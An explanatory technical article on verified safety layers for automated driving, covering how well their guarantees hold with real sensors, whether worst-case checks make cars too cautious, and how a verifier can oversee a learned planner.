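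The car's remaining options then depend on its speed. In a simulation by Koschi and his co-authors, a pedestrian walked onto a crossing against a red light while the car approached at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h). Once he was on the crossing, the car could avoid him only by swerving into the next lane, which might have been occupied. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), it could also have stopped in time.

Suppose a child who has been standing on the pavement runs into the road 15 metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car takes half a second to detect this and apply the brakes, and then brakes at 8 m/s², it is still moving at about 29 km/h when it reaches the child. At 30 km/h, it would have stopped after 8.5 metres. With the default rules, the verifier would have approved either speed, because it assumes that the child will stay on the pavement. Koschi and Althoff propose that the car switch to reducing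 the impact once a collision is unavoidable. By then, the outcome depends mostly on the approach speed the verifier allowed.

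## Do the guarantees hold for a real car with real sensors?

The certificate depends on the behaviour of other road users, a simplified model of the ego vehicle, and a description of the scene from sensors and a map. If the real car can stray further from its plan than the model allows, or if the sensors fail to detect a cyclist, the car can crash even though the proof is mathematically correct.

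### Testing the model against recorded drives

Zhao and colleagues gave formal methods their lowest score for realism because the calculations do not scale to detailed models. A simple model is acceptable, though, if its reachable sets are large enough to contain everything the real car does. This property is called reachset conformance. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) define it for a sequence of time steps k:

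R<sub>k</sub>(real car) ⊆ R<sub>k</sub>(model), for every k and every possible test case

A safety proof for the model carries over to the real car if and only if the model is conformant, meaning that its reachable set contains the car's. If a conformant model's reachable set avoids an obstacle, the car avoids it too. If the car can reach a place outside the model's set, an obstacle might be there, and the verifier would not detect the danger.

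Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real car, so researchers test the model against recorded drives. For each drive, they compute the model's reachable set and check whether it contains every measured state. If a measurement lies outside, they enlarge the sets of assumed disturbances and sensor errors until the model covers all the data. They try to keep these sets small, because larger ones make the verifier reject more plans.

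The test also depends on the algorithm that computes the sets, since some algorithms overestimate more than others. A recorded state may lie inside the model's set only because the algorithm made the set too wide, and it would lie outside if the car used a more exact one. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verifier to use the same algorithm as the conformance test or one that overestimates more.

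### A deviation outside the bound

Suppose a tracking controller halves the car's sideways deviation from its plan in every time step, while wind, bumps and steering errors push the car by an unknown amount w:

d<sub>k+1</sub> = ½ d<sub>k</sub> + w<sub>k</sub>

The engineers assume that w is at most 10 cm in either direction and that the car starts within 10 cm of its plan. They then record a drive:

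| Step | Measured deviation | Largest deviation in the model (w ≤ 10 cm) | Push needed to explain the measurement | Largest deviation in the model (w ≤ 16 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 cm | 10 cm | – | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 15 cm | 8 cm | 21 cm |
| 2 | 14 cm | 17.5 cm | 9 cm | 26.5 cm |
| 3 | **23 cm** | 18.8 cm | **16 cm** | 29.3 cm |
| 4 | 16 cm | 19.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 30.6 cm |

The model fails the test at step 3. The fourth column lists the one-step residual, which *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) defines as the measured state minus the state the model predicts without any disturbance. At step 3, the model predicts 7 cm, half of the previous 14 cm, so the disturbance must have been 16 cm. Raising the bound to 16 cm makes the model consistent with every recorded step.

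This matters in narrow gaps. The BMW in Pek's tests is 2.17 metres wide. Under the old bound, the deviation never exceeds 20 cm, so the car needs 2.57 metres and the verifier accepts a gap of 2.60 metres. That gap leaves only 21.5 cm on each side, and in the recorded drive the car would have scraped the side. Under the new bound, the deviation can reach 32 cm, so the verifier rejects any gap narrower than 2.81 metres.

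A bound of 13 cm would be enough for the model's sets to contain the whole recording, because several smaller pushes could add up to 23 cm by step 3. But the car replans constantly, so a new plan might begin at step 2 with the measured 14 cm. The model would then allow at most 20 cm at step 3, and the car would again be outside the sets. The bound therefore has to hold from every state in which a check may begin.

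The residuals can also show where a model is wrong. *To Learn or Not to Learn* applies Lützow and Althoff's method to a four-rotor drone model that leaves out the change in lift near the ground. The method assigned almost the entire disturbance to the vertical speed, the quantity this effect acts on. Engineers can then enlarge only the bound for that quantity.

### Conditions nobody recorded

Conformance is defined over every possible test case, but engineers can check it only on recorded ones. Suppose they have recorded thousands of stops on dry and wet roads, and the model covers them all with a planned braking deceleration of 4 m/s². From 15 m/s, the car needs 28 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. On ice, its tyres may provide only about 1 m/s², and the same stop takes about 113 metres. The recordings would not reveal this difference because they include no stops on ice.

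Additional drives help if they take place under the same conditions. For example, if the bound is the largest error in 99 drives, the error in the hundredth drive exceeds it only if that error is the largest of all 100. If conditions are the same for all the drives, each is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance of exceeding the bound is 1 in 100. After 999 drives, the chance is 1 in 1,000.

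If every recorded drive was on ice-free roads with new tyres and no trailer, this argument doesn't apply to driving on ice, with worn tyres or with a heavy trailer. A manufacturer can limit the certificate to the recorded conditions, but the car must then detect when it has left them.

### What the verifier takes from perception

The verifier assumes the map and the list of detected objects are correct, apart from stated measurement errors. It needs such a list even when the main planner is an end-to-end network that does not produce one.

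| What the verifier takes as given | What happens to the certificate if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The sensors have detected every relevant object | It does not cover the missing object |
| Position and speed errors stay within their bounds | The predicted area may be too small, so the certificate no longer holds for that object |
| Every object has the right class | The verifier applies the wrong physical limits and traffic rules to the object |
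| The map is correct | The verifier may rule out movements that are legal and likely |
| The traffic-light state is correct | The rule check uses the wrong colour, and the collision check may rule out cross traffic that has a green light |

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. Phantom road users account for people hidden behind a van, but not for someone in plain view whom the software overlooks. With the values from their test drives, a car at 54 km/h needs 32.6 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle and 18.5 metres to swerve around it. If the software first reports the obstacle at 30 metres, the car can no longer stop in time and can swerve only if the next lane is free.

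**Position and speed.** In the earlier example of a car following another at 15 m/s, the verifier used a minimum speed of 9 m/s for the car ahead and allowed the ego vehicle to wait 1.70 seconds before braking. If the true speed is 8 m/s, the car ahead can stop in about a metre less than the verifier calculated. In the worst case, the ego vehicle hits it while carrying out a verified trajectory.

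The size of the error bounds is therefore crucial. Pek took them from the Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements into an estimate of each object's state and also calculates the uncertainty of that estimate. He used one standard deviation in each direction as the bound. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 32 per cent of them are larger than that. Half of these are harmless, as when a car is further away than measured, which leaves about 16 per cent on the dangerous side for each quantity. Althoff and Dolan had used a range that contains 99.7 per cent of the errors for their own car's position. A wider range would have made Pek's proofs stronger and his car more cautious.

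The predictions depend on classifying each road user correctly. Under Koschi's default limits, a standing pedestrian can move 2 metres within two seconds, while a cyclist starting from a standstill can cover 7 metres. If the software mistakes a waiting cyclist for a pedestrian, the predicted area is 5 metres too short. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist allows for higher acceleration but applies the wrong rules about where the person may go, so it isn't always harmless.

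An incomplete map usually makes the car more cautious. In one of Pek's recordings, a vehicle ahead turned into a parking area that was not on the map. The program then predicted that vehicle's motion from physical limits alone, and the area it might reach soon covered the ego vehicle's own position. Seven checks in a row failed, and Pek concluded that the map has to be complete. An incorrect map is more dangerous. If roadworks have turned a lane over to oncoming traffic and the map still shows the old direction, the verifier will rule out oncoming cars in that lane.

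If the software mistakes a red traffic light for green, the monitor may report that the plan obeys the law when the car is about to run the light. The opposite error makes the car stop unnecessarily.

A failed check prompts the car to use its fail-safe trajectory, but a missed object or a wrong map does not, because the check still passes. This can happen even when no sensor is defective. Zhao and colleagues point out that the safety standard ISO 26262 deals with failing components, whereas ISO 21448 also covers danger that arises while every part works as designed, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun.

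### The BMW test drives

Pek's team tested the safety layer on 13 and 14 August 2018 at a fenced BMW site near Maisach in Bavaria. Over 127 drives, the BMW 7 Series reached up to 15 m/s (54 km/h), in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. It used its own cameras, radar and lidar to detect foam dummies of a car and a pedestrian placed on the road. No other traffic was allowed on the site. The team added simulated moving cars to the computer's description of the scene and gave the foam pedestrian a simulated walking speed.

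| Situation | Speed when the fail-safe trajectory began | What the car did | Highest sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car in the lane | About 10 m/s | Braked and stopped just in front of it | – |
| Foam car in the lane, at higher speed | 13.1 m/s | Swerved into the left lane | 4.4 m/s² |
| Simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | 13.8 m/s | Braked | – |
| The same, with the shoulder available | 12.5 m/s | Swerved onto the shoulder | 4.1 m/s² |
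| Foam pedestrian with simulated crossing | 12.2 m/s | Swerved into the left lane | 4.8 m/s² |

The car avoided a collision in every drive. This shows that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, even in rain, and that the software works with real detections of stationary objects. It does not show that the sensors estimate the speed of moving objects well enough. No test had the software control the car around real moving road users. It only analysed recordings of them in city traffic.

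Some assumptions were also optimistic. Pek and Althoff assumed in these drives that other vehicles accelerate and brake at no more than 5 m/s². A car at 13.9 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops about 7 metres earlier than this assumption allows. The planner relied on accelerations of up to 8 m/s² for swerving, but the highest value measured was 4.8 m/s². If the tyres could provide only 4.8 m/s², the swerve at 15 m/s would need 22.6 metres instead of 18.5.

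The most important measurement is the car's deviation from its planned trajectory, which reached 2.25 metres. Pek's program represented the car by three circles with a radius of 1.4 metres, which left a margin of at most about 30 centimetres on each side. If a car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane deviated sideways by 2.25 metres, it would cross the lane marking by about 1.6 metres. If it deviated that far along the road, it could hit an obstacle it had planned to stop for. The proofs applied to the planned trajectory and did not allow for deviations that large, so they did not cover the whole drive, even though the car avoided the obstacles.

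Pek writes that the deviations could lead to a collision in the worst case and that conformance still has to be shown. He suggests computing controllers and reachable sets in advance for short manoeuvres, using disturbance bounds from earlier test drives. The prototype's code and hardware were also unverified, so a programming error or brake failure could still have caused an accident. ASIL D, the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

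The 127 drives are also too few to show statistically that the system is safe. If they had been a random sample of critical situations, a record of no collisions would rule out only collision rates above about 2.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They were not a random sample, because the team designed the situations.

### Bounds with a probability attached

Since no finite set of recordings can establish a bound that always holds, some researchers use bounds that hold with a stated probability. A common method is conformal prediction. Suppose developers compare 99 detected positions with the true positions and rank the errors from smallest to largest. For 95 per cent coverage, they take the 95th error, say 40 cm, as the bound. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it exceeds 40 cm only if it takes one of the five highest.

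The method works for any distribution of errors, whereas Pek's bounds and Althoff and Dolan's assume a normal one. It does require the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, point out that the states along a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before.

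In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) replace fixed disturbance sets with conformal bounds. Their robots plan from camera images, using a neural network that predicts how a compressed version of the image will change. They measure the network's errors on held-out data, derive a bound from those errors, and use it to compute reachable sets. They tested the method on tasks such as navigation and picking up objects, but not on road vehicles.

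The bound has to hold at every step of a plan, so Nath and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. For a 95 per cent guarantee over 30 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 1 in 600, and the method needs at least 599 measured errors. With fewer, the bound becomes infinite and no plan passes. By the same arithmetic, a failure probability of 1 in 100 million requires about 100 million measured errors. ASIL D is not directly comparable because it concerns component failures per hour, but it gives an idea of how far a 95 per cent bound is from the usual standard for safety-critical parts.

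*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) applies statistical bounds to a physical car at one-tenth scale. The researchers estimated the disturbances from 261 measured steps in three drives, and checked the reachable sets on a separate drive:

| Target coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 98.2% |

The researchers concluded that the guarantee held on real data, although the last value falls slightly short of its target. The percentages would fit a test of about 55 steps with one or two misses, and that is too few steps to distinguish 98.2 from 99 per cent. The researchers also found that an estimate from a single drive was too optimistic because it missed the variation between drives.

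### What 95 per cent promises

A 95 per cent bound on position error holds in 95 per cent of all the situations in the data, but it can hold much less often under certain conditions. Suppose 10 per cent of the recorded situations are in rain. If the bound holds in 99 per cent of dry situations and only 59 per cent of wet ones, it still holds in 95 per cent overall (0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59).

The bound also fails often in absolute terms. A car that checks its plan 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, and at 95 per cent coverage the bound fails for a given object in about 3,600 of them. Most of these failures are harmless, because a collision also requires the object to be close and to move in an unfavourable way. But they cluster in time. If heavy spray causes them, they may all fall within the same three minutes, when the car most needs a correct bound.

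If conditions change after the measurements, which researchers call distribution shift, even the average no longer holds. In the example, if half of the situations in autumn are in rain, coverage drops to 79 per cent with the same software and bound. The planner can also cause a shift. Emergency manoeuvres are rare in ordinary driving, so a bound measured there may be too small for a fail-safe swerve. Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the starting positions and goals when collecting data, and by keeping the planned states within the region the data covers. They still have to assume that errors during operation are exchangeable with the measured ones.

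Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the bound during operation instead. After every miss, the program widens the bound considerably, and after every success it narrows the bound a little. This limits the average miss rate over time, even under distribution shift. Over T steps, the average differs from the target by at most

(max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + λ) / (T λ)

Here α<sub>1</sub> is the miss rate at the start and λ determines how strongly the program reacts. If both are 0.05, the miss rate can differ from the target by at most 20/T. At ten steps per second, a drive of almost seven minutes has 4,000 steps, so the difference is at most half a percentage point. A five-second emergency manoeuvre has only 50 steps, so the difference can be as much as 40 percentage points. With a target of 5 per cent, the bound could fail in up to 45 per cent of the steps.

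Huriot and colleagues use this method to decide when a controller should hand over to a learned backup that tries to steer to safety. They call the result a "soft" guarantee. In two simulated environments, one with a simple car that had to steer around two obstacles, the method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold. The guarantee limits how often a network overestimates safety compared with its own estimate one step later, but it does not limit the number of collisions. If the cameras miss an obstacle in both images, the two estimates may agree, in which case the program would not widen the bound.

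## Does worst-case verification make a car too cautious?

A car drives more slowly when its verifier allows for a child who might run into the road, and every other movement the verifier allows for slows it too. If the verifier allows for too many, it will reject every plan that moves the car forward.

### How predictions fill the road

A vehicle that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction may be 4 metres from its expected position after one second, 16 metres after two and 64 metres after four. The assumed traffic rules exclude much of this area, but they still allow a car in the next lane to move over.

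*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) describes an ego vehicle about to pass a slower vehicle in the adjacent lane. The slower vehicle may change lanes at any time, so within a few seconds the area it might occupy covers both lanes. If the planner must find a single trajectory that avoids this area for the whole planning horizon, the ego vehicle has to brake and stay behind, even though its own lane is free. A human driver would pass, because the slower vehicle cannot block both lanes at once.

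In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) explain that a plan verified against the worst case does not account for what the car will see later or how it could respond. They consider such verification practical only over short horizons.

Pek and Althoff write that the areas predicted for other vehicles grow quickly and can make the verifier reject many plans. Their fail-safe trajectories address this because the car only has to verify the first part of its plan and a short escape maneuver. In Da's simulation, the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and approaches a vehicle moving at 1 m/s. While the ego vehicle is far behind, it can still brake if the slow vehicle pulls out. Once the ego vehicle is close, Koschi's merging rule applies, and the prediction excludes the slow vehicle's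 lane change because it would be illegal.

Under that rule, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 m/s² for both vehicles, the slow vehicle must leave a gap of about 16 metres. The ego vehicle needs only 9 metres if it reacts within 0.3 seconds, or 15 if it brakes at 4 m/s². It can therefore avoid a collision at every moment and can pass, provided that the slow driver obeys the merging rule.

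### The freezing-robot problem

Robots that move through crowds of pedestrians have a similar difficulty, which Trautman and Krause (2010) call the freezing-robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings exceed a certain level of complexity, the planner judges every path forward to be unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause argue that uncertain predictions have little to do with why a robot gets stuck in a crowd. In a dense enough crowd, even a robot that knew everyone's future path might find no way through. People get through because they make room for one another, and a planner that treats them as independent moving obstacles does not account for this.

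Growing uncertainty is less of a problem than lack of room for a verifier that needs only a short fallback, because the verifier can update its predictions in every planning cycle. Lack of room remains a problem wherever the car cannot stop halfway. For example, a car turning left across oncoming traffic must either stay behind the line or clear the oncoming lane, so its fallback has to cover the rest of the turn.

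Suppose the turn takes three seconds and the speed limit is 50 km/h. An oncoming car that keeps to 50 km/h covers 42 metres in that time. The verifier also allows for acceleration to 60 km/h, which raises the distance to 50 metres. The worst-case assumption therefore adds 8 metres, so the turning car must wait for a gap about half a second longer. A pushy driver who expects the oncoming car to brake at 1.5 m/s² needs only 35 metres.

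Merging is harder. In traffic at 10 m/s, with equal braking for all cars, a merging car that reacts within 0.3 seconds needs 3 metres in front of it. The driver behind, with a reaction time of one second, needs 10 metres. If the merging car is 5 metres long, the verifier therefore accepts only gaps of at least 18 metres, and the car can never merge if the gaps in traffic are only 12 metres. The induction proof still holds, because a car that waits at the end of the ramp is safe.

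### Does a safe gap invite others to cut in?

Critics also argue that a car that keeps a large safe distance encourages other drivers to move into the gap. The car then has to drop back, which opens another gap. Althoff and Lösch tested this in their 2016 paper *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on a motorway, US Highway 101.

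They treated each recorded vehicle as an automated car that drove exactly as its human driver had but could react within 0.3 seconds. For human drivers they assumed a delay of two seconds before full braking, a compromise between the time people take to start braking and the time they take to reach full braking. They assumed all vehicles could brake at 8 m/s². When both cars travel at 15 m/s, the safe following distance is then 30 metres for a human driver and 4.5 metres for an automated car.

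| Gaps shorter than the safe distance | Boulevard | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| While following, human | 51.63% | 61.02% |
| While following, automated | 3.26% | 1.09% |
| Just after a cut-in, human | 48.29% | 78.60% |
| Just after a cut-in, automated | 10.62% | 14.12% |

The percentages exclude gaps longer than five times the safe distance. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3, the automated cars' share while following rises only to 4.12 per cent on the boulevard and 1.46 per cent on the motorway.

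An automated car could therefore keep roughly the distances people already keep, and would rarely need more. Following more closely would not prevent cut-ins, since in about a quarter of them the gap was already too short for a human driver before the other car moved in. Althoff and Lösch suggest that when an automated car detects a merge, it should start to slow down but not brake fully to restore the distance at once.

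The result depends heavily on the assumption that both cars can brake equally hard. In that case, the automated car needs a gap of only 7.5 metres at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If it can count on only 4 m/s² for itself, as in Pek and Althoff's test drives, while the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s², the gap grows to 47 metres. That is close to the German rule of thumb, which drivers in dense traffic seldom follow, so a car that estimates its own braking cautiously would leave the large gaps that the critics describe. The recordings also come from dry roads, and the study assumes that the car tracks every vehicle around it without extra delay.

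### 6,157 checks in Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff measured how often their safety layer would intervene in ordinary traffic. They used the four drives around Munich in March 2019 on which Koschi tested his predictions. The drives took place on a Wednesday afternoon in commuter traffic, on city streets and country roads, and averaged 23 minutes.

A human drove the car, and the program ran its checks after the drives. At each moment, it took the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended plan and looked for a fail-safe trajectory over five seconds. Pek and Althoff report the drive with the most failures, in which 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed (98.36 per cent). They examined the other 101 one by one.

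| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Priority rules missing from the map | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver found no trajectory in a safe situation | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

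The 54 unjustified failures make up about 0.9 per cent of the checks, or roughly 12 seconds of the drive. A passenger might also see no reason to brake when the sensor data are merely uncertain. Including those cases raises the share to 1.2 per cent.

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and reduced the car's speed by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff expect passengers would not immediately notice it. This seems optimistic, because slowing by that much from the average speed of about 12 m/s means braking at roughly 2 m/s², the threshold for unnecessary braking in rule R-G2.

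The low failure rate is good evidence that verification is not too cautious on a road where the car has priority, as it did for most of the route. It is weaker evidence for merging and turning. The largest group of unjustified failures came from priority rules missing from the map. In one case, the driver began to turn right, and the program predicted that an oncoming car would turn left into the same lane. Adding the rules should remove most of these failures. The drives also do not show how traffic would have responded if the layer had braked.

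### Crossing, merging and overtaking

Da, who works for the automated-driving company QCraft, compared two planners in simulation. The first looks for a single trajectory that avoids every area other vehicles could reach. The second plans a separate response for each course of events. Da ran each planner on 100 variations of every scenario, and repeated the crossing and turning tests ten times.

| Scenario and outcome | One trajectory | Several responses |
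|---|---|---|
| Crossing: ego vehicle goes first | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Oncoming car turns left: ego vehicle goes first | 33.8% | 57.4% |
| Overtaking a slow vehicle: success | 0% | 100% |
| Merging: ego vehicle gets in before the fourth car passes | 30% | 88% |
| Merging: collision | 16% | 5% |

At the crossing, the other car either held its speed of 10 m/s or braked at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds. The first planner had to avoid the areas the other car could occupy in either case, so it usually gave way even when the other car braked. While overtaking, the first planner averaged 5.0 m/s and the second averaged 9.9 m/s.

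These figures overstate how much caution a safety layer like Pek and Althoff's adds, because the first planner had no short verified part with a fallback. The overtaking failure, for instance, disappears with the merging rule and a fallback that ends in braking. In the turning scenario, the ego vehicle had priority, but the other driver might ignore it. A verifier that assumes other drivers obey the law would let the ego vehicle go first more often, at the risk of a crash with a driver who turns anyway.

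The merging results are more worrying. The first planner took longer to find a gap and also crashed more often, so its caution did not make it safer. Some of the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example when one car braked and the car right behind it did not, and neither planner could always avoid a collision.

A crowded pedestrian crossing leaves even less room. A car starting from rest at 2 m/s² needs three seconds to move 9 metres, about its own length plus the width of the crossing. Under Koschi's default limits, a standing pedestrian can walk 4 metres in that time. The car can go only when nobody who might cross is within 4 metres of its path, so it may wait for minutes outside a busy station. The law requires part of this wait, because pedestrians have priority at the crossing. Human drivers shorten the wait by edging forward until someone lets them through.

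Recent papers repeat the complaint that worst-case verification makes cars too cautious, often without measuring the effect. Fan, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* that approximate reachability analysis often overestimates risk and can leave the car without any permitted plan. Their experiments measure computing time and accuracy, but not how cautiously a car drives.

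### Planning a response to each future

Da's second planner produces what he calls a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future. A strategy has to meet two requirements:

- **Causality.** If two futures look the same up to a certain moment, the car's trajectories for them must be identical up to that moment plus the sensing delay. The car cannot respond to a lane change before it has detected one.
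- **Safety.** Each trajectory must avoid a collision in its own future, but not in the others.

Suppose the slow vehicle will either stay in its lane or start to move over after two seconds, and the sensing delay is 0.1 seconds. The ego vehicle's two trajectories must match for the first 2.1 seconds. After that, one may continue past the slow vehicle while the other brakes or changes lanes.

Da proves that a car following such a strategy will not collide. At any moment, several futures may fit what the car has seen, including the real one. The causality requirement makes the trajectories for all of these futures identical up to that moment, so the car has been following the right trajectory without knowing which future it is in.

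This flexibility depends on working sensors. Da acknowledges that if the sensors fail after the car has made its plan, the car can no longer tell which branch to follow, and there may be no single trajectory that is safe in every future. A fail-safe trajectory avoids this problem because the car can follow it from memory, without sensing.

The proof also holds only if the list of possible futures is complete. In Da's crossing scenario, the other car had only two scripted choices, whereas a real driver can brake at any moment and by any amount. The more futures the planner distinguishes, the more computing it needs. The sensing delay of 0.1 seconds is also optimistic compared with the 0.3-second reaction time in the other studies.

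Leung and colleagues let the car respond at every instant. Before the drive, they use the Hamilton–Jacobi method to find all relative positions and speeds from which the car can no longer escape a collision with another car, and store them in a table. On the road, a controller looks up the current state in this table 100 times a second and restricts steering and braking only when the car is close to one of the stored states.

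A test on a full-size car used a manoeuvre in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes, as at a motorway junction. The ego vehicle avoided a collision even when the other car behaved dangerously. But the table covers only one other car. In dense traffic, avoiding one car may put the ego vehicle in the path of another, and a table covering all of them would be far too large.

### Slowing down before the verifier has to brake

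Sometimes the car's caution is justified, but it drives badly because its planner does not anticipate the verifier. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s. The distance it can see shrinks from 50 to 15 metres, and a stationary vehicle might be hidden just beyond. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, it can stop within 15 metres only from about 11 m/s or less.

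They compared three planners:

- A planner that ignored hidden vehicles held its speed and could not stop in time when one appeared.
- The same planner with a verifier drove normally for two seconds and then made an emergency stop, whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated sharply until the verifier intervened again.
- A contingency planner slowed down early and smoothly, and could still stop if a vehicle appeared.

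The contingency planner builds a tree of possible trajectories and keeps a branch only if the car could still brake to a safe stop from the end of it, whatever else happens. From the remaining branches, it chooses the trajectory that scores best in the optimistic case, where no hidden vehicle appears. The car can therefore put off the decision to stop until it has seen more of the road.

Checking fallbacks for many future states makes the ride smoother, but it does not raise the safe speed at the crest. It also takes more computing time than checking them only for the next state. With the reported settings, the program may consider about 16,500 candidate segments in each planning cycle, although discarding the worse ones first avoids many of the time-consuming checks.

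The planner must also know the verifier's rules, so engineers can no longer design the two entirely separately, though they can still keep the final check as an independent layer. Nyberg and colleagues tested the method only for speed control in a single lane, with perfect detection of everything in view.

### Expecting others to make room

A car that waits for an 18-metre gap cannot merge into traffic where the gaps are 12 metres long unless it expects the driver behind to slow down. Neither a strategy nor a contingency plan changes this. For robots in crowds, Trautman, Ma and colleagues developed a statistical model in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* in which people and the robot cooperate to avoid each other. A planner with such a model can choose a path that is blocked now but will open as people step aside.

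Modelling everyone together takes a lot of computation. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), the number of samples that a sampling planner needs grows as 2<sup>2nT</sup> for n people and T time steps, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> for five people and ten steps. Modelling each person independently is fast, but Trautman finds that it makes the robot too cautious or too aggressive.

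A verifier already assumes that other road users will not drive into the ego vehicle from behind. If it also assumes that a driver will cooperate by braking at 1 m/s² to let the ego vehicle in, many more merges pass the check, but the proof no longer covers a driver who is looking at a phone or refuses to give way. The ego vehicle can reduce this risk by moving towards the lane marking, waiting until the other driver has visibly slowed down, and only then verifying the merge without the extra assumption. This takes longer and works only if the driver responds.

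Another way to shrink the predicted area is to learn how people usually behave. Da describes work by Li and others that sorts drivers into types learned from data and predicts a smaller area for each type. He points out that such methods generally lose the safety guarantee, since a driver may not fit the type the software has chosen.

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, adjust the predicted region a person might enter according to how confident the robot can be in its model of that person. The region is small for people who behave as expected and larger for those who do not. However, the bound relies on behaviour observed so far, and a pedestrian who has walked steadily along the pavement for ten seconds can still turn into the road.

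### Faster sets from a neural network

Fan and colleagues trained a neural network, called a neural operator, to compute reachable sets in place of the usual set calculations. It learned from a million examples that a conventional program had produced. In simulated scenes with one car, the conventional program took 10.3 seconds per time step and the network took 0.1 seconds.

Recall, the share of the conventionally computed area that the network's area covers, was 98.6 per cent after one step and 95.1 per cent after five. By the fifth step, the network's area was therefore missing, on average, about 5 per cent of the area in which the car could be, so it is no longer an over-approximation and the proof fails.

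The network's verdict matched the conventional program's in all 200 test scenes, 100 with one car and 100 with two. With so few scenes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. Fan and colleagues list the incomplete coverage as a limitation. Engineers could add a margin to the network's output, but they would have to prove that it is always large enough, and a large margin would make the car more cautious again.

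Computing time was also a smaller obstacle than the comparison suggests. Pek and Althoff's simpler models needed only about 36 milliseconds in all, less than the network needs for a single step. A faster program could allow a more detailed vehicle model or more frequent checks, which would remove some unnecessary caution. It would not shorten the wait at the ramp, where the predicted areas are large mainly because of what other drivers are free to do.

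## Can a verified safety layer make a learned planner safe?

Fan and colleagues put a neural network inside the verifier, so its results were no longer proven. With a safety layer, a neural network instead serves as the planner, and a conventional program checks each plan before the car carries it out.

### The argument and its conditions

The proof behind TUM's safety layer holds for any intended trajectory, so the planner can be an opaque neural network or, as in the 2020 test, a program that ignores all other traffic.

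Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a high-performance controller that drives until safety conditions are at risk of being violated, and a verified baseline controller that then takes over.

The argument covers only safety, and a safe command can still cause a journey to fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that existing filters mainly check collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints or stay out of restricted areas.

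The safety argument requires a plan to check, a correct description of the scene, a fallback at every step, and a check that finishes in time. The plan is the easiest of these to obtain. Some end-to-end networks output only steering and throttle, but the checker can calculate where the car will be after holding that command for one planning cycle and attach a fail-safe trajectory from there.

The fallback has to pass its own check before the car needs it, because braking does not help a car that is already too close to the one in front. A learned planner can also have trouble after an intervention. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network that learned by imitation can make compounding errors in situations that are rare in its training data. An emergency stop may create such a situation, and the network may then need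 several attempts to propose an acceptable plan.

Each step of the check takes time, which reduces the safety margin. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends that monitors intervene before the margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking. If the check is late, a car can follow a stored fail-safe trajectory if it has one. Otherwise, it has to follow an unchecked plan or improvise.

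### Rejecting a plan and replacing it

In its simplest form, a safety layer rejects a bad plan and substitutes another. Dinh, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving*, built a prototype of this kind at the company IVEX:

1. The planner sends one or more candidate trajectories.
2. For each point of a trajectory, the checker computes the worst-case position and speed of every other road user, using assumed limits on speed, acceleration and braking.
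3. Safety rules, including those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, determine which limits apply to the ego vehicle at that point, and the checker lists the violations.
4. Another component weighs the risk of the candidates and selects one. If none is safe enough, it takes an emergency manoeuvre from a stored library.

IVEX wrote the rules in its own formal language and used a solver to look for conflicts, such as one rule that requires a change to the left lane while another requires a change to the right. The solver then generated the checking code. This code took less than 40 milliseconds on a microcontroller for cars to check a five-second trajectory among 30 road users.

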